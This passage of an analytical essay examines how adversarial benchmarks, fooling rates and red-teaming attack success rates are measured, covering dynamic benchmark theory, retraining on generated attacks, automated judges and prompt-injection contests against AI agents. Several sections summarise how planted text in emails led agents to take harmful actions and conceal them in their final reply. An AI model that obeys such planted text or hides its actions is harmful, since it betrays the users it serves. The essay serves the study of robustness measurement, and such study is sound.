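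If retraining had removed the weakness on Y instead, the test error would have fallen from 5.5% to 0.5%, but the fooling rate would have fallen only from 32.5% to 30%. The fooling rate can therefore understate a large improvement as well as overstate a small one.

Researchers could partly correct for this by sorting the attempts by type and weighting each type's error rate by its share of the test data. After X is repaired, 1,000 attempts would include about 50 on Y, of which 25 would succeed. The estimated error rate on Y would be 50%, give or take 14 points, and the estimated test error would be 5.0%, give or take 1.4 points. But researchers would have to know which types matter. The attempts within each type would also have to be about as hard as the test examples, which is unlikely when people are trying to fool the model.

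### Narrow repairs, exhausted annotators and forgetting

Retraining may repair even less than a whole type. The winning team in the 2022 contest fooled the model by changing the year of a date. A model trained on such questions could learn to discount matching days and months without learning to compare dates. The trick would then stop working, although the model still couldn't compare dates. *LoopTool* (2025) describes a related problem in language models that call software tools. Repeating the cases that a model had failed on wasn't enough for it to master them. New cases with the same structure and difficulty but different content worked better.

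The fooling rate can also fall because annotators run out of ideas. After the repair in the example, they succeed on 2.5% of attempts, while writing ordinary test examples at random would succeed 5.0% of the time. They do worse because they are still concentrating on X. An annotator who makes 20 attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success on Y, and would then have to work out why that attempt worked. A fooling rate below the ordinary test error is therefore a sign that the annotators are stuck.

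A different search may still find many errors at that point. In *ArenaBencher* (2025), a program rewrote test items to target the weaknesses of language models, and even models that had looked robust did notably worse on the rewritten items. These items were harder when the program used feedback from three models rather than one.

A model can also forget. Kiela and colleagues warn of cyclical "progress", in which annotators focus so heavily on one weakness that the next model loses abilities it needed in earlier rounds. Suppose researchers train each new model only on the latest round, so that learning X brings back the weakness on Y, and vice versa. Annotators spend 60% of their attempts on whichever type currently fools the model. The fooling rate is then 30% in every round, while the test error alternates between 5.0% when the model is weak on Y and 0.5% when it is weak on X.

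*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this sort of feedback more generally, in models whose use changes the data they have to predict. It proves that repeated retraining settles down if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that this is because the improvement from each retraining has to outweigh the shift in the data that the new model causes. Annotators make that shift large, because they abandon a trick as soon as it stops working. The proof doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which they don't have. When retraining does settle, no other model would do better on the data that the final model leads to, but a different model might lead to different data and have a lower error on it.

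Automated data collection shows similar reversals. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) had AI agents repeatedly create training data for a model and use the results to improve the next batch. Of the 23 settings in which the agent continued after reaching its best score, 18 ended below that score and the other five returned to it. Some decline is expected because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Still, in 10 of 24 settings, no later attempt beat the agent's first valid one.

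### Will annotators eventually find everything?

Kiela and colleagues reply that forgetting and cycling needn't last. They argue that if researchers keep using data from earlier rounds, annotators will keep exploiting the remaining weaknesses until retraining has fixed them all. They compare this to software testing, where developers should keep old tests after writing new ones. In the example, annotators would move from X to Y, the researchers would train on both, and the test error would fall to zero.

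This requires annotators to find every weakness that matters, including those on kinds of text the project doesn't show them. The ten passages in Wallace and colleagues' experiment could hardly have revealed a weakness on court transcripts. Retraining has to fix whole types of weakness, not just particular tricks, and the checkers have to keep wrong labels out of the training data. Someone also has to keep paying annotators to search as successes become rare.

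Even if all these conditions hold, reaching "the limit" may take many rounds. Annotators tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, and these needn't be the most common. If a model had 100 equally common weaknesses and each round removed one, 20 rounds would reduce the test error by only a fifth. Some descriptions of the method leave out the conditions. According to *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), the cycle "can be repeated endlessly to create stronger models and harder benchmarks".

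### A theory of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what repeated rounds can guarantee mathematically. Let D be the distribution of all the examples of interest and D₀ the distribution of the ordinary training data. Each round has three steps:

1. Model builders train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current training data wrong.
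2. Annotators return the examples from D that this classifier gets wrong, in proportion to how common they are in D.
3. The researchers mix D₀ with the errors from all rounds so far, and this mixture is the training data for the next round.

The final model is a majority vote among the classifiers from all rounds, and its error is measured on D. The main results assume that some available classifier gets every example right. The annotators are idealised and never miss an error or choose a wrong label. They also return only examples the model gets wrong, so the theory has no fooling rate and covers only whether the rounds improve accuracy.

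If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for a perfect majority vote. Each new classifier is right on every example that an earlier one got wrong, so at most one of the three is wrong on any example, and the other two outvote it.

If ε is above zero, some errors can overlap. Half of the second classifier's training data consists of the first one's errors. It may get at most ε of the whole mixture wrong, so it repeats at most 2ε of those errors. If D₀ and D are the same, the first classifier is wrong on at most ε of D, so both are wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is only wrong where at least two classifiers are, so after three rounds:

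error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

The bound is 2.75% when ε = 5% and 0.11% when ε = 1%. If D₀ differs from D, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures the distance between them. With ε = 5% and d = 10%, the bound is 6.75%, still much better than the 15% that the theory guarantees for the first classifier alone.

More rounds may not improve on this. Suppose that ε is 10% and D₀ is the same as D. The first classifier gets 5% of D wrong, and a twentieth of these errors (0.25% of D) form a hard core. The second classifier gets the core wrong too, along with a new 4.75% of D. Its error rate is therefore 5% on D and 5% on the first classifier's errors, both within the 10% limit. The third classifier gets the core and another new 4.75% wrong, and this pattern can continue for 20 rounds. Annotators report the core every time, but it is only a twentieth of each round's errors, so the model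 builders can stay within their limit without ever fixing it. From the third round on, the vote is wrong on exactly the core.

In this example, only the vote improves. The newest classifier still gets 5% of D wrong after 20 rounds, just as the first did. This matters because projects like ANLI keep the latest model instead of taking a vote among the models from all rounds.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the available classifiers are flexible enough, then for any number of rounds and any weighting of the rounds, some distribution D and some permitted sequence of classifiers leave the vote with an error of at least ε²/8. They conclude that rounds beyond the third have no provable benefit. This is true of how the error scales with ε, but 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, so later rounds could still reduce the error considerably. The theorem also shows only that a bad sequence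 is possible, and a good sequence might reach zero error.

To see whether bad sequences occur in practice, the researchers simulated the process on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They kept only examples that a base model had got right, so a perfect score was possible. They then trained a series of models, giving more weight each time to examples that earlier models had got wrong. In 100 runs on the photographs and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the vote stayed above zero, even after 20 rounds or more. Runs whose early models shared a core of errors tended to end with a higher error (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68). The vote's error in the same early rounds hardly predicted its final error.

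These simulations had no annotators, and the models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters. The researchers measured error on the models' training examples, so the stall may largely reflect how little the models could fit. A large pretrained model could probably learn these examples almost perfectly.

Wrong labels make the theoretical results worse. Suppose 5% of the examples have one of two labels chosen at random. Any classifier will disagree with about half of those labels, or 2.5% of all examples. If it makes real errors on another 1%, then 71% of what the annotators return is noise. In the theoretical analysis, when the share of random labels is larger than ε, they can make up a substantial part of the training data within a few rounds. Human checkers would remove some of this noise, but the analysis assumes annotators without checkers.

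Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a better guarantee. It runs the three-round process three times and takes a majority vote within each run. Each new run starts from the ordinary data plus the errors of the earlier votes, and a final vote combines the three results. If D₀ is close enough to D, the error is at most of order ε³. However, the design needs nine rounds of model building and is more complicated to organise. Its error also has a floor, at ε³/2.

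This matters for Kiela and colleagues' reply, because even keeping all the earlier rounds and having perfect annotators doesn't guarantee continued progress. Real projects won't necessarily stall after three rounds, though, because the theory ignores sample sizes and so leaves out the benefit of having more data. That benefit was probably important for Wallace and colleagues, whose model got only a few hundred new examples in each round.

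### Successful attacks can be poor training data

In the theory, all the errors that annotators return are equally useful for training. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested how useful different attacks are. They took a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI and then on ANLI's first round, trained it further on attacks that programs had generated from that round, and tested it on all three rounds.

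The program TextFooler replaces important words with similar ones. It changed a correct statement that the music project Big Data "did not produce any albums in 2007" to "Massive Data did not engender any albums in 2007". The other main methods imitate human attacks. Direct imitation trains a language model on the first round to write a hypothesis for a given passage and label. A second version, ICE, adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. ICE often recombines phrases from old attacks. For example, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to make "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

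| Additional training data | Attack success rate | Correct labels | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 94–98% | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 76–87% | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 78–88% | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The success rates cover three versions of the BERT model and only count attacks with correct labels. TextFooler's attacks succeeded most often, but training on them cut accuracy on the first round by 20 points and hardly changed accuracy on the third. The imitations succeeded less often but raised accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points. More generated text alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the same two methods imitated ordinary examples from SNLI and MNLI, the resulting models scored about 34% or less on every round, roughly chance. Direct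 imitation of only 1,024 of the 16,946 human attacks still produced a model that scored about 36% on both later rounds.

The results for hate speech are weaker. ICE raised AUROC on the two later rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but these gains are about the size of the standard errors. Direct imitation didn't raise it on either round.

For the three ANLI rounds, Sinha and colleagues also report correlations of −0.98, −0.76 and −0.57 between an attack's success rate and the accuracy of the model trained on it. All three can be reproduced from just four points in the published figures (the human attacks, TextFooler and the two imitation methods), so they are weaker evidence than they appear that more successful attacks make worse training data. With four points, the p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong by chance) is 1 minus the size of the correlation.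 This matches the published values of 0.24 and 0.43 for the later rounds but gives 0.02 for the first, so the published 0.20 is probably a misprint.

Even the p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence, because it is the smallest of nine in the same table and the correlation depends almost entirely on TextFooler. The other three success rates lie between 76% and 78%. The experiment provides one clear counterexample, which is enough to show that a high success rate doesn't guarantee useful training data, but not that higher success generally makes the data worse. Similarly, *AutoDataBench* (2026) treats maximum difficulty as the right aim for test items but not for training data, which should fall within a range of difficulty.

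Training on the imitated attacks made the model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary examples. Before any adversarial training, the BERT model scored 90% on SNLI and 86% on MNLI. Training on ANLI's first round reduced these scores to 82% and 77%, and adding ICE's attacks reduced them to 75% and 66%. Meanwhile, accuracy on the first round rose from 21% to 44% and then to about 50%. Forgetting is a likely reason for the losses, because the researchers trained the model on the ordinary data first and the attacks afterwards. Other projects mixed the two kinds of data and largely avoided this problem.

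Nobody tried new attacks on the retrained models, so their fooling rates are unknown. Annotators attacking them could have looked for weaknesses that retraining on the imitated attacks had not fixed or had even created.

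## How does the measure carry over to models that write free text?

In classification and question answering, annotators supply the right answer with each example, so a program can check whether the model's answer matches. When a model writes free text, the same request may have thousands of acceptable responses. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty when they introduced Dynabench, and suggested either turning such tasks into multiple choice, with wrong options that are hard to rule out, or asking the annotator whether the model's text is good enough.

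Both suggestions have drawbacks. A multiple-choice format tests whether a model can recognise a good text, not whether it can write one. Asking the annotator to judge the model's output creates a conflict of interest if the annotator earns a bonus for fooling the model, so someone else still has to check the judgment. Kiela and colleagues thought extending the measure to free text needed more research but was "definitely doable".

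The closest equivalent today is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. Its measure is the attack success rate, and the terms correspond roughly like this:

| Classification | Free text |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Red-teamer |
| Example | Prompt or conversation |
| Target label | Goal of the attack |
| Validator | Judge (a person or a program) |
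| Validated fooling rate | Attack success rate |

Judgements of free text are harder to reuse. Once two people have confirmed that a statement contradicts a passage, researchers can use that statement to test any later model. A red-teaming judge assesses a single output, so every new output needs a new judgement, even if it comes from the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once may then fail ten times.

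A language model can also resist attacks by refusing requests, which an NLI model can't do because it has to pick a label. A language model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so researchers have to measure needless refusals as well.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt to fool a classifier is a single example, but an attempt to misuse a chatbot can be a long conversation, so researchers have to decide where one attempt ends and the next begins. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who each spent 45 minutes trying to draw harmful output from language models. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. The average attempt took 6.7 exchanges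 and the longest took 26. The 52 successes came from about 550 exchanges, so the success rate per exchange is 9.5%.

Counting successes per hour avoids having to divide conversations into attempts. The participants succeeded about 3.5 times per hour, but they found the work mentally and emotionally tiring, so they might not have kept up this pace for a whole day.

Large public competitions have much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with 464 participants and 13 models. The models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out a task, and participants could plant text in something the agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing this in its final reply. Participants held 271,588 chats and could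 submit an attack for judging after seeing the agent's response. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions. Submitting only promising chats raises the rate per submission, so the rate per chat is more comparable to the fooling rate.

The rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers hid the models' names and varied which one appeared first, but participants could switch between models and reuse successful attacks. A few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models ran with a separate reasoning step. These factors could easily change the order of models with similar rates, but they probably don't explain a seventeenfold gap.

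For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. If participants were learning or running out of ideas, the two effects must have largely cancelled out.

An earlier, larger competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a similar overall success rate. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded.

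Some researchers count success per task or per person instead. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's, when a user or a document contradicts them. During training, another language model kept writing new attacks on the current version, which is an automated form of the cycle of fooling and retraining. In tests with 127 human red-teamers, the success rate per task fell from 36% to 12%, and the rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. These figures fit together if people made up to about 30 attempts at each task:

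before training: 1 − (1 − 0.015)^30 = 36%

after training: 1 − (1 − 0.004)^30 = 11%

Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, count the people who succeed. In their ten-day contest with 11 challenges, about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the final one. Including the 287 people who registered but didn't take part would lower these figures to 42% and 15%. Because players had so many days to keep trying, the solve rate mostly reflects whether a motivated person eventually succeeds.

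| | People | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* | 20 | 82 | 52 | 63% per attempt |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% per chat |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% per attempt |
| Guo and colleagues, before training | 127 in total | – | – | 36% per task, 1.5% per attempt |
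| Guo and colleagues, after training | 127 in total | – | – | 12% per task, 0.4% per attempt |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 | – | – | 34% to 98% of players |

These rates can't be used to rank the models across studies, because the goals, the rules, the definition of an attempt and the red-teamers' skills all differ.

### When one success is enough

A sentiment classifier that misreads one review in a hundred is still useful. If an agent can be tricked into leaking a company's passwords, one success may be all an attacker needs. The relevant quantity is then the chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the lowest and highest rates in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, and assuming independent attempts, an attacker would need this many:

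| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8 | 34 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |

The difference between the models matters a lot if an attacker gets only a few attempts before someone notices, but much less if the attacker can make thousands at little cost. The contest had about 20,900 chats per model on average, and participants broke all 13 models. Its $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attempt.

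We could instead count the forbidden behaviours that anyone managed to produce, which is close to the worst-case measure that Kiela and colleagues had in mind. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attackers produced all of them on all 22 models, so this measure can't rank the models. The models do differ in how many attempts were needed. On a subset of the collected attacks, one query was enough for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models.

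Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything. A single example can prove that a dangerous output is possible, and developers can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it occurs. They need a rate to tell whether the fix made attacks harder or whether another model is safer.

### Attack success and general ability

Guo and colleagues found that the model that was harder to attack had also improved at related tasks. On one set of conflicts between developers' and users' instructions, its score rose from 83% to 95%. When the researchers gave it a safety policy, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its scores on harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones rose on one test and hardly changed on another, so the fall in unsafe responses wasn't due to the model refusing more.

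However, its accuracy on difficult science questions stayed at 83%, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose only from 93% to 94%. In a comparison of chat responses with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 71% to 66%. Attack success per task thus fell by about two thirds, while accuracy barely changed and the quality of ordinary conversation fell slightly. This is unsurprising, because the training was about whose instructions to follow, but it is another case in which a model became much harder to fool without becoming more accurate in general.

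Dziemian and colleagues compared more models than any of the classification studies and found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the capable models, was the easiest to attack. With 13 models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, and the participants' uneven effort adds noise. Still, the result does not support using attack success as a stand-in for general quality.

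### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions, comparable quantities and accurate measurement. The first requires researchers to specify what counts as success, which attack goals they are sampling from, what information and resources the attacker has, and how several outputs combine into one result. Many papers don't say how they combine outputs, though this choice can matter more than the attack itself.

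In one published comparison, an automated attack succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Llama 2, while another method succeeded 31% of the time. But the first method generated 392 outputs for each goal and chose the most promising, while the second generated only one. If a single output has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

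Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and, without modifying them, sampled 50 answers to each from a small Llama 2 model. For 83% of the requests, the judge classed at least one answer as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had a success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. That study used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that sophisticated methods should outperform simple repetition before anyone calls them effective.

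Another problem was that some of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the "political activities" category, complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but a model that answers a harmless question hasn't been fooled, and counting its answer as a success is like scoring a classifier against a wrong label.

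Judges add errors of their own. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

The term f(1 − α) creates an error floor, as labelling errors do for the fooling rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. The models can still appear to differ:

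| | t | f | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Researchers therefore need to check t and f separately for each model and each type of attack, even if they use the same judge for both models and it is equally accurate on each. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

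### How reliable are automated judges?

Red-teaming projects produce far more output than people can read, so a language model often judges it instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human ratings. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and kept the outputs that one judge, StrongREJECT, classed as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or above counted as harmful.

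The paper lists the results as "harmful (1437, 78%)" and "harmless (5205, 22%)". The percentages look swapped, because 1,437 is 21.6% of the 6,642 total and 5,205 is 78.4%. Swapping the counts instead would also make the numbers match, but it would contradict the paper's statement that the number of outputs decreases from rating 1 to rating 5. Three of the five ratings count as harmful, so with decreasing counts, at most 60% of the outputs could be harmful.

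People therefore agreed with StrongREJECT on only about one in five of the outputs it flagged. In ANLI, by comparison, checkers confirmed about half or more of the claimed errors in every round. The sample of flagged outputs deliberately covers every combination of attack and model, so the one-in-five figure isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general. But the figure is low enough that an unchecked attack success rate is hard to trust.

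The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half of which people had rated harmful. The judges' average accuracy was about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement between judges didn't make their verdicts reliable, because on some types of request they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

The title overstates this result somewhat, because the sample contains only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. That excludes most plain refusals, which almost any judge would classify correctly. Every harmless output in the sample had fooled StrongREJECT, and similar judges probably share some of its weaknesses, much as models related to a target do badly on examples that fooled it. The four judges would presumably be more accurate on a random sample. The finding still matters, because an attack success rate counts the outputs that a judge flags.

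False alarms are especially damaging when an attack gets many tries. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 1,000 harmless outputs. One of the five attacks generated up to 10,000 outputs per request. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

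To make this correction, the researchers multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. This leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed. For single outputs, the full correction is:

true rate = R × P + (1 − R) × M

Here R is the share of outputs that the judge flags, P is the judge's precision and M is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. If R is 10% and P is 21.6%, the researchers' correction gives 2.2%. If 1% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, the true rate is 3.1%. The researchers can't estimate M because nobody rated the unflagged outputs, though rating even a small random sample of them would help.

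Another solution is to choose goals that a program can check. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, although a language model usually judged whether the final reply concealed it. Guo and colleagues used only training tasks that code could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. They left out requests for harmful content because judging them is too subjective. Using only checkable goals makes the measurement more reliable but excludes many of the outputs that people worry about most.

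### Exams made of questions that models fail

Some projects use models' failures to build an exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions with short, definite answers. Before experts could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on four models, or six if the question had no image. For questions with an exact answer, every model had to fail. For multiple choice, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers and organisers then selected questions for the public set of 2,500.

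About 19% of the attempts therefore fooled all six models, but this figure doesn't give the fooling rate for any one model. Each model must have failed on at least 19% of the attempts. If the models failed equally often and their errors were independent, each would have to fail on about 76%, since 0.76 to the sixth power is 0.19. Each model's own rate could be anywhere in that range or higher, depending on how much the models' errors overlap.

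The 19% also depends on how the writers worked. They could revise a question and try again, and they were competing to write difficult questions rather than ones people usually ask. Nobody had checked the answers at this stage, so 19% is only a claimed rate. The paper warns that questions which merely stump models "are not necessarily high quality".

Accuracy on the finished exam doesn't measure robustness either, because the organisers selected questions that the models used in the filter had got wrong. Four of those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the exam. The organisers attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, and they advise against reading small gains near zero as progress.

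Reviewers didn't have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check, so the organisers later had experts examine two samples of 200 questions, and removed or revised problematic types of question between the two. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, though the margin of error with 200 questions is about five percentage points. The filter probably made the problem worse. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained.

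The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The organisers' audit of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. As with the checks on ANLI, the rule for settling disagreements changes the result considerably.

These figures depend only on whether the model's final answer is right, so they aren't directly comparable with the results of Zhai and colleagues, who also looked for faults in the written solutions.

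Some questions have more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A model that reasons correctly from 1 million is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter as one that models can't answer.
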